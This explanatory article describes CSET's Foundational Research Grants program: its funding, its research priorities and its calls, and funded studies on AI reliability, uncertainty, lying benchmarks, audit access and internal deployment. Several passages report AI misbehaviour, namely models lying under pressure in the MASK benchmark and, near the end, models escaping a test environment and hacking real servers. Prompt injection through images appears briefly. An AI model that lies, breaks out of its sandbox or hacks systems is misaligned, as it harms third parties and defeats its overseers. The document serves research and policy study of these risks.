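# CSET Foundational Research Grants: funding calls and research priorities

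## The grant program and its standing research priorities

Foundational Research Grants (FRG) is a grant program of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Through FRG, CSET pays outside technical teams to study questions about artificial intelligence that bear on national security over the long term. In the rest of CSET, which had 63 full-time staff in 2023 according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), in-house fellows and analysts do most of the research, writing for officials on subjects such as export controls, the AI workforce and China's military technology. FRG funds outside teams because some questions, such as whether a safety technique that works on today's AI models will still work on much larger ones, need people who build and test such models. CSET says the projects should clarify the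 technical issues that underlie questions of strategy or policy.

CSET launched the program in 2022, together with the Emerging Technology Observatory, its collection of public data tools. FRG's staff also run workshops for policymakers and technical experts, including one in 2024 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Helen Toner directs FRG with support from Andrea Guerrero, according to the program's July 2026 page. Toner also heads CSET. She joined its founding team in 2019 and was director of strategy and of FRG when CSET named her interim executive director, effective September 2, 2025, to succeed Dewey Murdick. CSET still called her interim in April 2026 but now lists her as executive director.

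### Where the money comes from

CSET's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts potential risks from advanced AI among its focus areas and that employed Toner as a senior research analyst before she joined CSET. It funded the think tank's launch in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. In 2021 it made two grants for general support, $8 million in January and $38.92 million over three years in August. Open Philanthropy described the August grant as an addition to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. The three grants total $101.92 million, which is consistent with CSET's figure of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, although CSET put the last increase at $42 million.

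Other donors give much less. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more. Some money also comes from the AI industry, which FRG's grantees study. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund gave between $200,000 and $499,999, and Google Research and Microsoft each gave between $15,000 and $199,999.

Neither CSET's reports and announcements nor Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions give a budget for FRG or name a funder specifically for it. CSET calls it a "multimillion dollar" function, which is plausible because the program page lists nine grantees and the first two calls offered up to $750,000 per project.

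### Four areas of interest

FRG publishes its priorities as areas of interest and calls for research ideas. An area of interest is a standing topic on the program's web page, with no deadline or set amount of funding. A call invites applications for funding on one topic by a given date. CSET has issued three calls: on AI assurance in 2023, on the release of frontier models in 2024, and on risks from models used inside the companies that develop them, which the page listed as in progress in July 2026. The four areas of interest do not correspond exactly to the calls.

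The match is exact in the area of assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system is safe enough for its intended use. When a system has one job in a known setting, engineers can list the conditions it will meet and test it under them. This approach breaks down for general-purpose systems, which people can use or adapt for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It breaks down further in open-ended domains, where nobody can list and test every situation and use in advance. A coding assistant or a tutor, for example, may receive almost any request. In CSET's 2023 *Call for research ideas*, the program's staff judged that no established method suited large systems of this kind. FRG wants to know whether suitable methods are likely to appear, and how quickly. The answer would help officials decide whether to plan for such systems in high-stakes and safety-critical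 work or to assume that this will remain unwise for the foreseeable future. Because FRG is partly asking for a forecast, a well-argued case that suitable methods are unlikely to appear would be as useful to an official as a new technique.

The area called "technical tools for external scrutiny" concerns how outsiders can check privately held AI systems, which becomes more important as AI affects more of public life. Giving outsiders access can expose users' personal data, weaken security and reveal a company's intellectual property. Privacy-protecting software and features built into hardware may reduce these risks, and FRG wants to find out how well such methods work in practice. The findings would help legislators who are considering mandatory audits, because effective tools would let them require real access without forcing companies to hand over their data or models. Without such tools,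 legislators have to choose between shallow audits and a serious loss of confidentiality.

CSET's description of "frontier AI risks and regulations" is much less detailed. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems at or just beyond the current cutting edge and expresses an interest in the questions and policy challenges they raise, but it doesn't pose a specific question. The two calls issued since the start of 2024 each supply one, the first about how frontier developers release a model and the second about how they use it internally. Read together with those calls, the area bears on whether governments should regulate a model at public release or earlier. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner said the think tank as a whole would also expand its work on the security and governance implications of progress at the frontier.

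"AI security and nonproliferation" concerns theft and other unauthorized use. The more capable a model is, the more it matters that its developer can keep it from people who should not have it. FRG wants to support work that makes such protection more feasible, rather than forecasts. This work matters for policy because rules about who may use a powerful model assume that the developer controls access to it. A government that doubts this would have to demand better security first or look for other means of control. By the end of 2023, CSET counted the security of AI against adversaries among the topics FRG had funded, but no call has been devoted to it or to external scrutiny as a topic in its own right.

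### The hardware area that disappeared

The list of areas has probably changed over time. *Foundational Research Grants*, from the grant directory The Shareway, lists only three: assurance, security and nonproliferation, and "hardware-based mechanisms for governing AI". The hardware area covered whether it is technically feasible to use AI chips to influence the development and deployment of AI, an approach specialists call compute governance. Its appeal is that advanced chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and restrict their sale, whereas software is easy to copy.

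CSET's current page mentions hardware only under external scrutiny, as one possible way to let outsiders examine a system without exposing its owner's secrets. This role is narrower than limiting what owners can do with their chips. The hardware would help an auditor run a confidential test that a company has agreed to or a regulator has ordered, but it would not itself be a means of control.

The evidence for the older list is second-hand, and the date of the change is uncertain. The Shareway's entry is undated, and several of its other fields contain only placeholder Latin. It repeats a distinctive point from the 2023 call about the gap between assuring small specialized components and assuring large general-purpose systems, which suggests that it was compiled after that call. Another directory entry, Grantable's *Foundational Research Grants*, is dated May 23, 2025 and lists the current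 four areas. If both clues are sound, CSET dropped the hardware area between 2023 and the spring of 2025. No older copy of CSET's own page has been found to confirm this. CSET has given no public reason for the change, and it never issued a call devoted to compute.

### Two grants without a matching call

FRG can fund research when no call is open. At least two projects it funded could not have come from the 2023 call, given their timing, and neither is about assuring large AI models.

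One grant went to the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, for work on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository where programmers download Python software. Mohanan (2023) made the grant public in *Announcing the launch of PyPI Malware Reporting and Response project* in June 2023, before the first submissions to the assurance call were due. PyPI then held over 450,000 packages. Anyone who found malicious code had to email the administrators, who sorted the messages by hand. This process handled growth and duplicate reports badly, and it had no way to take down threats automatically. The foundation planned to spend a year building a better one.

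PyPI's administrators began by measuring how they were handling malware reports. The *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) lists 1,303 email threads to the security address between March and mid-August 2023, for a team of four. Most reports got a response within about eight hours. After the team moved the mail into a shared inbox, the share of reports answered within an hour rose from 68% to 80%, and the share that waited more than 12 hours fell from 10% to zero. These figures suggest at most that the team was overlooking fewer reports, because the samples were very small (59 conversations before the move and 31 after it) and the share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%.

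PyPI made the larger change in March 2024, described in *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). It added a "Report project as malware" button to every project page for logged-in users, who must give a reason and link to the suspicious file or lines of code. It also introduced a trial API that lets security researchers' software file reports directly.

PyPI added a quarantine function in August 2024. Until then, administrators could do little with a suspect project except delete it, which is nearly impossible to undo. Quarantine hides a project from the index that installation tools use and stops its owner from changing it, but an administrator can still restore it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that the team had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of December, then cleared one and removed the rest. Automatic takedown, one of the original aims, was still only an idea. Under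 one proposal, reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user, would trigger quarantine without an administrator. That would matter most at night and on weekends, since PyPI had only one full-time security employee.

CSET has not explained which area of interest this grant serves, and the link to AI is indirect. Much AI software is written in Python, and attackers can reach its developers through PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on litellm, a package that connects programs to language models. Malicious releases ran as soon as a user installed them, collected passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a remote server. Delays between the first report of such malware and its removal lead to more victims.

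The grant to OpenMined fits an area of interest, external scrutiny, far better. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for studying data without taking possession of it. FRG supported its work for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The initiative goes back to March 2019, when a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings on Facebook. Governments and technology companies then promised, among other things, to examine whether recommendation algorithms lead users toward violent extremist material. Outside researchers could hardly check this without access to sensitive company data, so New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter set up the initiative in September 2022 to find a way around the problem. OpenMined reports that Microsoft pledged $500,000, so CSET was one of several backers.

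The software is called PySyft. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how it works. The company installs a PySyft server on its own cloud infrastructure and loads the relevant data. A researcher elsewhere writes an analysis and tests it on mock data with the same structure as the real data. The researcher then submits the code, which the company can review, and the server runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

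A result can itself reveal something about an individual, so the system uses differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to each answer. In its standard form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but noisier answers. Each query uses up part of a total allowance, the "privacy budget", whose size the company sets.

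The first phase ended in November 2023, before CSET was due to select any projects from its first call. By then, four outside researchers had queried LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion. OpenDP describes LinkedIn's dataset as having about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed in one session. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

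The pilot established that outsiders can get meaningful answers from a company's internal data without receiving the data. OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight of AI goes further than the pilot can support. Both companies took part by agreement and set the privacy budgets themselves, and the software was not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help. The researchers worked from logs of what the algorithms had recommended, and the analyses that OpenMined highlights concern job postings, suggestive videos and fairness, not the extremist material that prompted the initiative.

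OpenMined soon extended its approach from recommendation algorithms to frontier models. In 2024, with FRG's support, it ran a testing exercise between the AI company Anthropic and the UK government that CSET calls the first of its kind. The exercise used new infrastructure meant to let governments and researchers examine a proprietary model while its developer keeps control of it.

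## The 2023 call on assuring general-purpose AI

CSET's first call offered to fund research on how feasible it will be to assure general-purpose AI in open-ended domains. It covered deep learning systems, which are large neural networks that learn from data. CSET began its argument by sorting engineers' existing assurance methods into two groups.

Some assurance methods suit traditional software, in which programmers write explicit instructions. A reviewer can trace an autopilot's behavior to particular lines of code and the requirements those lines serve. A deep learning model's behavior depends instead on a vast number of numerical parameters set during training, and nobody can predict its response to a given input just by reading them.

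Other methods suit autonomous systems that do a specific task in a specific environment. Engineers can test a car's automatic emergency brake, for example, under set assumptions about speeds, road surfaces and obstacles. But it is hard even to establish what a general-purpose chatbot can do, a difficulty CSET raised again in its 2024 call, *Expanding the Toolkit for Frontier Model Releases*.

Companies were nevertheless already deploying these systems despite their major flaws. The forecast that CSET wanted matters because officials have to make some decisions long before they have the evidence. Suppose a health ministry is planning hospital software that will stay in service for 20 years. If there is a clear path to assurance, the ministry can leave room for a general-purpose model to recommend drug doses later, but otherwise it should design the software so that no dose ever depends on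 one.

### Six kinds of research

CSET welcomed proposals from several branches of computer science and from other fields that deal with assurance. It listed six kinds of work as examples:

1. A case that a particular assurance method will, or won't, remain useful as models grow. CSET's own example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.
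2. A forecast of how reliable general-purpose systems will be in 10 or 20 years, compared with today's standards for safety-critical systems. A team might give a best guess and a best case for a model that advises pilots, and set both against the failure rates that aviation allows. CSET suggested building on Lohn (2020).
3. An analysis of whether a known flaw will last. Candidates include adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. CSET pointed to Shamir and colleagues (2019) on why adversarial examples are so widespread.
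4. An assessment of how testing practices need to change. An evaluator who once checked a product against a fixed list of tasks might, for instance, have to test it again whenever users find a new use for it. CSET cited Khlaaf (2023) here.
5. An assessment of how far existing approaches to systems safety can help. This discipline looks at the whole system, including its operators and procedures. A project could examine whether an engineer's approval makes it safe to let an unreliable model propose settings for a power plant. CSET cited Jatho and colleagues (2023).
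6. Work on new problems, or new assurance methods, for large language models and for multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data. One example would be a study of whether instructions hidden in a photograph can make a model ignore its user.

The third kind matters most for the hospital decision. CSET distinguished "hiccups", which engineers fix as a technology matures, from fundamental weaknesses of this kind of system. An official can wait for a hiccup to be fixed but has to design around a fundamental weakness. A falling error rate doesn't show which of the two a flaw is, because the flaw may still never become rare enough for safety-critical use.

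### Four acceptable answers

CSET's staff suspected a gap between how well engineers can assure small, specialized components and large, general-purpose systems, but applicants could argue for any of four answers, including that there was no gap. The answers would have very different consequences for policy, which CSET did not spell out.

| Answer | Plausible consequence for policy |
|---|---|
| The gap exists and will persist | Keep general-purpose systems out of safety-critical roles |
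| The gap exists, but fairly simple extensions of current methods will probably close it | Plan for such uses and start adapting safety standards |
| The gap exists, and new approaches could close it | Fund the research, but don't rely on a date |
| There is no gap | Apply existing methods now |

CSET was less likely to support projects that only improved the best score on an existing safety benchmark, unless the team tied the improvement to an argument about general-purpose systems. It was also less likely to support research on one model architecture or narrow use unless the team considered what this meant for larger and more general models, or surveys of existing methods unless they examined how well those methods carry over to general-purpose systems.

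To see how a team could get past the first exclusion, suppose a new training method raises an image classifier's accuracy under adversarial attack from 60% to 66% on a standard benchmark, and the team asks for money to reach 70%. Even if the team succeeded, an official would learn almost nothing about general-purpose systems. The team could instead apply the method to a model that answers questions about any photograph, in three sizes, and test each size against attacks that the training didn't cover. The results would help answer CSET's question. If the gain held up at every size, that would be some evidence that extensions of current methods can close the gap, but if new attacks wiped it out each time, adversarial examples would look more like a fundamental weakness.

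### Reliability of image classifiers

Three FRG grants come close to the call's topic, but CSET's list of grantees doesn't show which call, if any, led to each. One went to Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University to study how reliable AI systems have become and are likely to be in the future. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) credited FRG in July 2023, before the call's first submissions were due, so at least some of that funding predates the call's selections.

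The researchers compared more than 500 image classifiers, of which they had trained 287 themselves. The classifiers did one of three jobs: recognizing 182 animal species in photographs from camera traps, identifying 62 types of land use in satellite images, or detecting breast cancer in lymph node tissue. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on five properties:

- accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data;
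- robustness to distribution shift, meaning the share of that accuracy it kept when conditions changed, for example when the photographs came from other cameras;
- adversarial robustness, meaning the share it kept under deliberate attack;
- calibration, or how closely its confidence matched how often it was right;
- out-of-distribution detection, or how well it could flag images that had nothing to do with its task.

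The average of the five was the model's overall reliability score.

The properties were largely independent. For most pairs, variation in one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other, so a buyer who knows a classifier's accuracy still knows little about how it will behave under attack. Some techniques improved several properties at once. Combining the outputs of several models raised the best overall score by an average of 0.12 over the best baseline, and fine-tuning large pre-trained models raised it by about 0.08. Only adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, produced large and consistent gains in adversarial robustness. Training methods that use information about subgroups in the data are meant to improve robustness to distribution shift, but they did not do so consistently.

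The overall score is useful for comparing models but can't show that one is safe, because a strong result on one property can offset a dangerous weakness in another. Corso and colleagues set no pass mark because the acceptable failure rate depends on the use. In aviation, the limit can be as low as one failure per billion hours. All three tasks are narrow, so the study falls on the specialized side of CSET's gap. Still, if evaluators have to measure five properties separately for a single-task classifier, they will have far more to measure for a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all its uses.

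### Uncertainty in language models

Tim G. J. Rudner's grant funds work on quantifying uncertainty in large language models, which bears on hallucination. A model that makes mistakes is less dangerous if it can warn users when it is likely to be wrong. In *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Rudner and Toner (2024) described the aim as systems that "know what they don't know". Rudner lists the grant as $700,000, awarded in June 2024, the month the paper came out. Rudner was then at New York University and is now at the University of Toronto. CSET's profile *Tim G. J. Rudner* also lists an AI fellowship at the think tank, so Rudner has ties to the funder beyond the grant.

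Rudner credits FRG in at least two papers. The first, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), deals with short factual answers. The researchers asked a model each question 10 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" counted as the same answer. In the simplest version of the method, if seven of the 10 answers fall into one group, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%.

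This confidence depends on a setting called temperature, τ. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and makes the answers more varied. Earlier researchers had fixed τ at 1 or 0.5. Lamb and colleagues chose the value that best fitted a set of questions with known answers, then tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of questions. The table gives results for one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

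| Question set | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | Fitted τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The fitted temperature also generally improved calibration and usually beat more elaborate methods, such as one that sets a separate temperature for each word. But with another way of computing confidence, it did slightly worse on Natural Questions than a fixed τ of 0.5.

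For open-ended domains, the main limitation is that the researchers fitted and tested the temperature on questions from the same collections, and real users may ask quite different ones. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), a thesis on related methods, has the same limitation. Its reliability guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the data the system later receives, and it leaves handling shifts between the two to future work.

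The second paper covers long answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Checking every claim in a long text is slow, so Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had a model answer the same prompt up to 20 times, at about 500 words each, and used a second model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the model knows the subject, the vectors should point in similar directions. If it is making things up, the answers should differ and the vectors should spread out. The score for *N* answers is

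*I* = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ / log *N*

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the vectors, scaled to add up to 1. The score is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are all at right angles to one another.

The score predicted factual accuracy better than every existing method in the comparison. It did best on book summaries written by the small model Phi 3.5 Mini, where it separated topics on which most claims were true from the rest with an accuracy of about 0.95 on the same scale from chance (0.5) to perfect (1). Scoring 20 answers took 1.8 seconds, compared with about 300 for the leading alternative. The labels used to measure accuracy were imperfect, since a language model had produced them by checking the claims against Wikipedia. Its labels matched the majority votes of other language models 76% to 91% of the time.

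The method can't identify which claim is false, and it fails when a model repeats the same error every time. The signal was also weaker for GPT-4.1 Mini on one dataset, because that model's answers stayed uniform in style even when they were wrong. If more capable models tend to behave this way, the signal will weaken just as people start to rely on them more, though one model is too little evidence of a trend.

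### Lying under pressure

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, received a grant for "measuring and mitigating AI deception". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), part of the center's work on the subject, presents a test of whether models lie. The paper's acknowledgments don't mention FRG, so the grant may not have funded it.

Hallucination and lying need different tests, because a model that repeats a falsehood it "believes" is mistaken but not dishonest. Ren and colleagues therefore gave each model a reason to misstate a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They also asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. The benchmark has 1,500 such cases, 500 of them kept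 private so that developers can't train on them.

Among 10 prominent models of the time, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). This is evidence against expecting dishonesty to disappear as models get larger. However, the correlation may overstate the problem, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition. Smaller models are less consistent, so fewer of their answers can count as lies.

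The researchers also tried two remedies on two older Llama 2 models. One added an instruction to be honest, and the other used training to shift a model's internal activity toward patterns associated with honesty. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% to 13.1%, but neither remedy came close to eliminating lies. Later work on remedies, such as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), also uses the benchmark.

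### The question in 2026

Researchers were still working on the basic problems three years after the call. *U-Space* (2026), an October paper on uncertainty in language models, says that recognizing when to defer remains difficult because models can present wrong conclusions fluently and with authority. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, makes a broader claim in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, that "we lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy". Schmidt Sciences funds such research and so has a reason to stress how much is missing, but its assessment is consistent with the limits of the studies above.

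In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences warns that companies are deploying frontier systems faster than methods for assessing them are developing. If this is right, the claim that there is no gap is the hardest of CSET's four answers to defend. It is still unclear whether the gap will close, and officials have less time to wait for an answer.

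## The later calls on model releases and internal deployment

The 2024 call was about how to release a new frontier model, a decision developers were already making without settled methods. Public debate often reduced this to a choice between "open" and "closed". In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, or trained parameters, so anyone can run the model and change it. If the model is closed, the developer tightly restricts access to the weights, and most people use the model through a website or an API, which lets their own software send it requests.

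CSET's staff rejected the simple choice between open and closed because it leaves out most of what a developer has to decide. Models can be partly open. For example, a company can let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. It also has to decide how to assess risks and benefits, how to watch for abuse after release, and what to tell others about the model. Two companies with closed models may differ on all of these points.

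Developers had few agreed best practices for such decisions and disagreed widely about the risks and benefits of each approach. Much of the work on how to make these decisions was happening inside companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. CSET's staff commended the companies for this but wanted publicly available tools, because outsiders can't hold a company to account for a decision if they don't know how it was reached, and because smaller developers face the same decisions with fewer resources to work out methods.

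CSET therefore asked for new tools and frameworks, not just commentary on existing approaches. It also accepted non-technical analysis and offered much smaller grants for simpler work such as position papers. A short paper on what a developer should do when it finds abuse could probably qualify. The main condition was a connection to the practical realities of release decisions, which a general essay on the merits of openness probably would not meet.

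CSET named three broad categories of work. Four FRG grants fund work close to these categories, though here too the link between grants and calls is unclear.

### Assessing risk before release

The first category covered ways to assess a model's risks and decide whether and how to release it. Examples included safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and estimates of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. CSET was also interested in new kinds of risk with no track record. It welcomed established methods from other fields.

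One topic was how to allow for uncertainty in different forms of release, since nobody can perfectly predict how people will use a model. CSET cited Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests in its developer's tests. If people can only send it requests, that figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk. If customers can also fine-tune it, a company that trains it on harmless support emails might end up with a version that refuses only 80, so the developer should repeat the test after several kinds of fine-tuning. If the developer publishes the weights, it has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards on purpose. The refusal rate is then almost irrelevant, and the developer needs to know what the model can do without safeguards.

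*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which argues for open-source tools to test open models, found no sign in public disclosures that developers of these models were comprehensively evaluating the risks that remain after someone removes the safeguards. Some companies may have run tests that they did not disclose.

Several leading developers had adopted responsible scaling policies, which commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. CSET said that the companies with such policies did not plan to open their models, so the policies gave no guidance on when open release is responsible. It wanted research to fill this gap. A policy written for closed models may rely on measures, such as blocking abusive users, that stop working once the weights are public. Later that year, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) called for a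 related addition to company policies.

Any such policy also has to define how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. FRG funded Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on defining these thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, credit FRG and discuss three kinds:

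- A compute threshold depends on how much computing power a developer uses. Regulators have adopted it as a first filter, but many other factors affect how dangerous a model is.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, which is still an imperfect proxy for risk.
- A risk threshold depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This is closest to the real concern, but estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and can span a very wide range.

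Because of this uncertainty, the team recommended leaving a margin of safety and measuring any increase in risk against an appropriate base case. The choice of base case can determine whether a model is released. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 25% with an existing open model and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only five compared with the existing model. A developer with a limit of 10 points would therefore release the new model only if it used the existing model as the base case.

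The team's first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop, Raman and colleagues added broader harms such as discrimination and economic disruption, and their definition of intolerable risk now includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They argue reasonably that such harms could build up gradually and do great damage. But it is much harder to set a threshold for these harms than for help with making a weapon, which a developer can test for before release. Developers can't test how millions of users will change a society's norms, and people will disagree about which changes are unwelcome.

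### Between open and closed

In the second category, CSET asked for ways to combine the benefits of open and closed release. Structured access, for instance, lets outsiders use a model under controlled conditions. Other methods are meant to make open release safer by limiting harmful fine-tuning or making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

Openness lets outsiders check a company's claims. CSET cited Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), whose *Trustless Audits Without Revealing Data or Models* concerns how to keep such checks possible when the model stays private. Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a model on its patient records, and the company denies it but won't show anyone its training data. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone ran a stated computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The company could publish a digital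 fingerprint that commits it to one dataset, then use such a proof to show that the model came from that dataset and that the dataset didn't contain the hospital's records. The hospital would get a reliable answer without seeing the data or the model.

Peter Henderson of Princeton University received an FRG grant to study the safety of different release strategies. The 2024 call had cited earlier work by Henderson and colleagues on limiting harmful fine-tuning and on the risks of letting customers customize a model. It is unclear which of Henderson's publications, if any, resulted from the grant.

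Percy Liang and Daniel Ho of Stanford University received a grant to study what type of access an outsider needs to audit a frontier model meaningfully. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, credit FRG and thank Liang for feedback. They point out that the debate over access overlooks an auditor's need for data and computing power. If more data and computing power can make up for limited access, companies may not have to reveal as much.

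To find out, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could use and how much of the audited model it could access. The lowest level of access covered only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the activity of the model's internal layers, one layer at a time.

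The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Among larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In the second audit, the developer might cheat by reporting the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final answer did no better than chance, however much data and computing power they used. Full access raised the average score to about 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

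The third audit tested whether probes could detect when a language model was lying. It used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which were instructed to lie in some of their replies. The table gives average scores on the same scale.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

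More data made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. On average, each layer after the first added 0.01 or less to the score, so a regulator might get most of the benefit by requiring access to a single layer. However, the probes did far worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made them slightly worse at detecting these lies.

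An auditor doesn't know in advance how a model will lie, so the lower figure is more relevant to policy. The study gives good reason to match access to the purpose of an audit, but it doesn't establish how much access is enough for a frontier model. The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might get better results from the same resources.

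### Monitoring after release

The third category concerned what a developer can do once people are using its model. CSET's staff thought public discussion neglected this stage. CSET doubted the assumptions, common among commentators, that monitoring was solved for closed models and unsolvable for open ones.

The call cited O'Brien (2023) on "deployment corrections", the changes a developer makes after deployment when it discovers a danger. Suppose a developer learns after release that criminals are using its model to write fake invoices. If it hosts the model, it can close their accounts, restrict the features they use or withdraw the model until it has a fix. But it may never find the criminals unless it keeps records of what users ask, and many business customers don't want their data kept. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, but it can release a safer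 version and ask websites to take down the old one. Legitimate users may depend on the model by then, so the developer should decide beforehand what would justify each step.

CSET also wanted developers to consider, and ideally measure, the effects of a release beyond the single model. In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST still described the best practices and basic terminology for monitoring AI after deployment as nascent (NIST, 2026).

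FRG has funded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, to develop a framework for monitoring AI agents after deployment. There is less time to correct agents' mistakes because they act on their own. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a reviewer who reads about it in the next day's log is too late to stop it. According to Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, its AI safety team is working on such a framework and has issued a first publication. This may be a September 2025 report on detecting agents' failures in real time, which is listed on Partnership on AI's *AI Agents* page, but it is unclear whether FRG funded that report.

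### The call on internal deployment

CSET listed FRG's third call, "Risks from internal deployment of frontier AI models", as in progress in July 2026. The call's detailed scope could not be established. Other researchers and FRG's director, in an op-ed, have explained why internal deployment is a separate problem, but their writing is not evidence of what CSET asked applicants to study.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Rules that take effect at release don't cover the time before it, which can be long. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

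The period may have become shorter since then, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but the evidence is thin. Their figure of three weeks for GPT-5 is only the time outside testers had with it, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly, and then gave it only to selected cybersecurity partners.

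A model can do particular damage inside the company that built it. It may have access to the company's code, computing clusters and model weights, and may help train its successors. Employees may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Delaney and colleagues focus on the danger that the model misbehaves on its own and the danger that an insider misuses or steals it. Either could lead to sabotage of safety research, a large cyberattack or an unauthorized copy of the model.

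Stix and colleagues add that companies have weaker incentives to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers, and may keep their best models to themselves to speed up their own research without helping competitors. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because companies disclose little about internal use.

Part of the concern became real in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from their test environment during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have led to a faster response. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before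 deployment.

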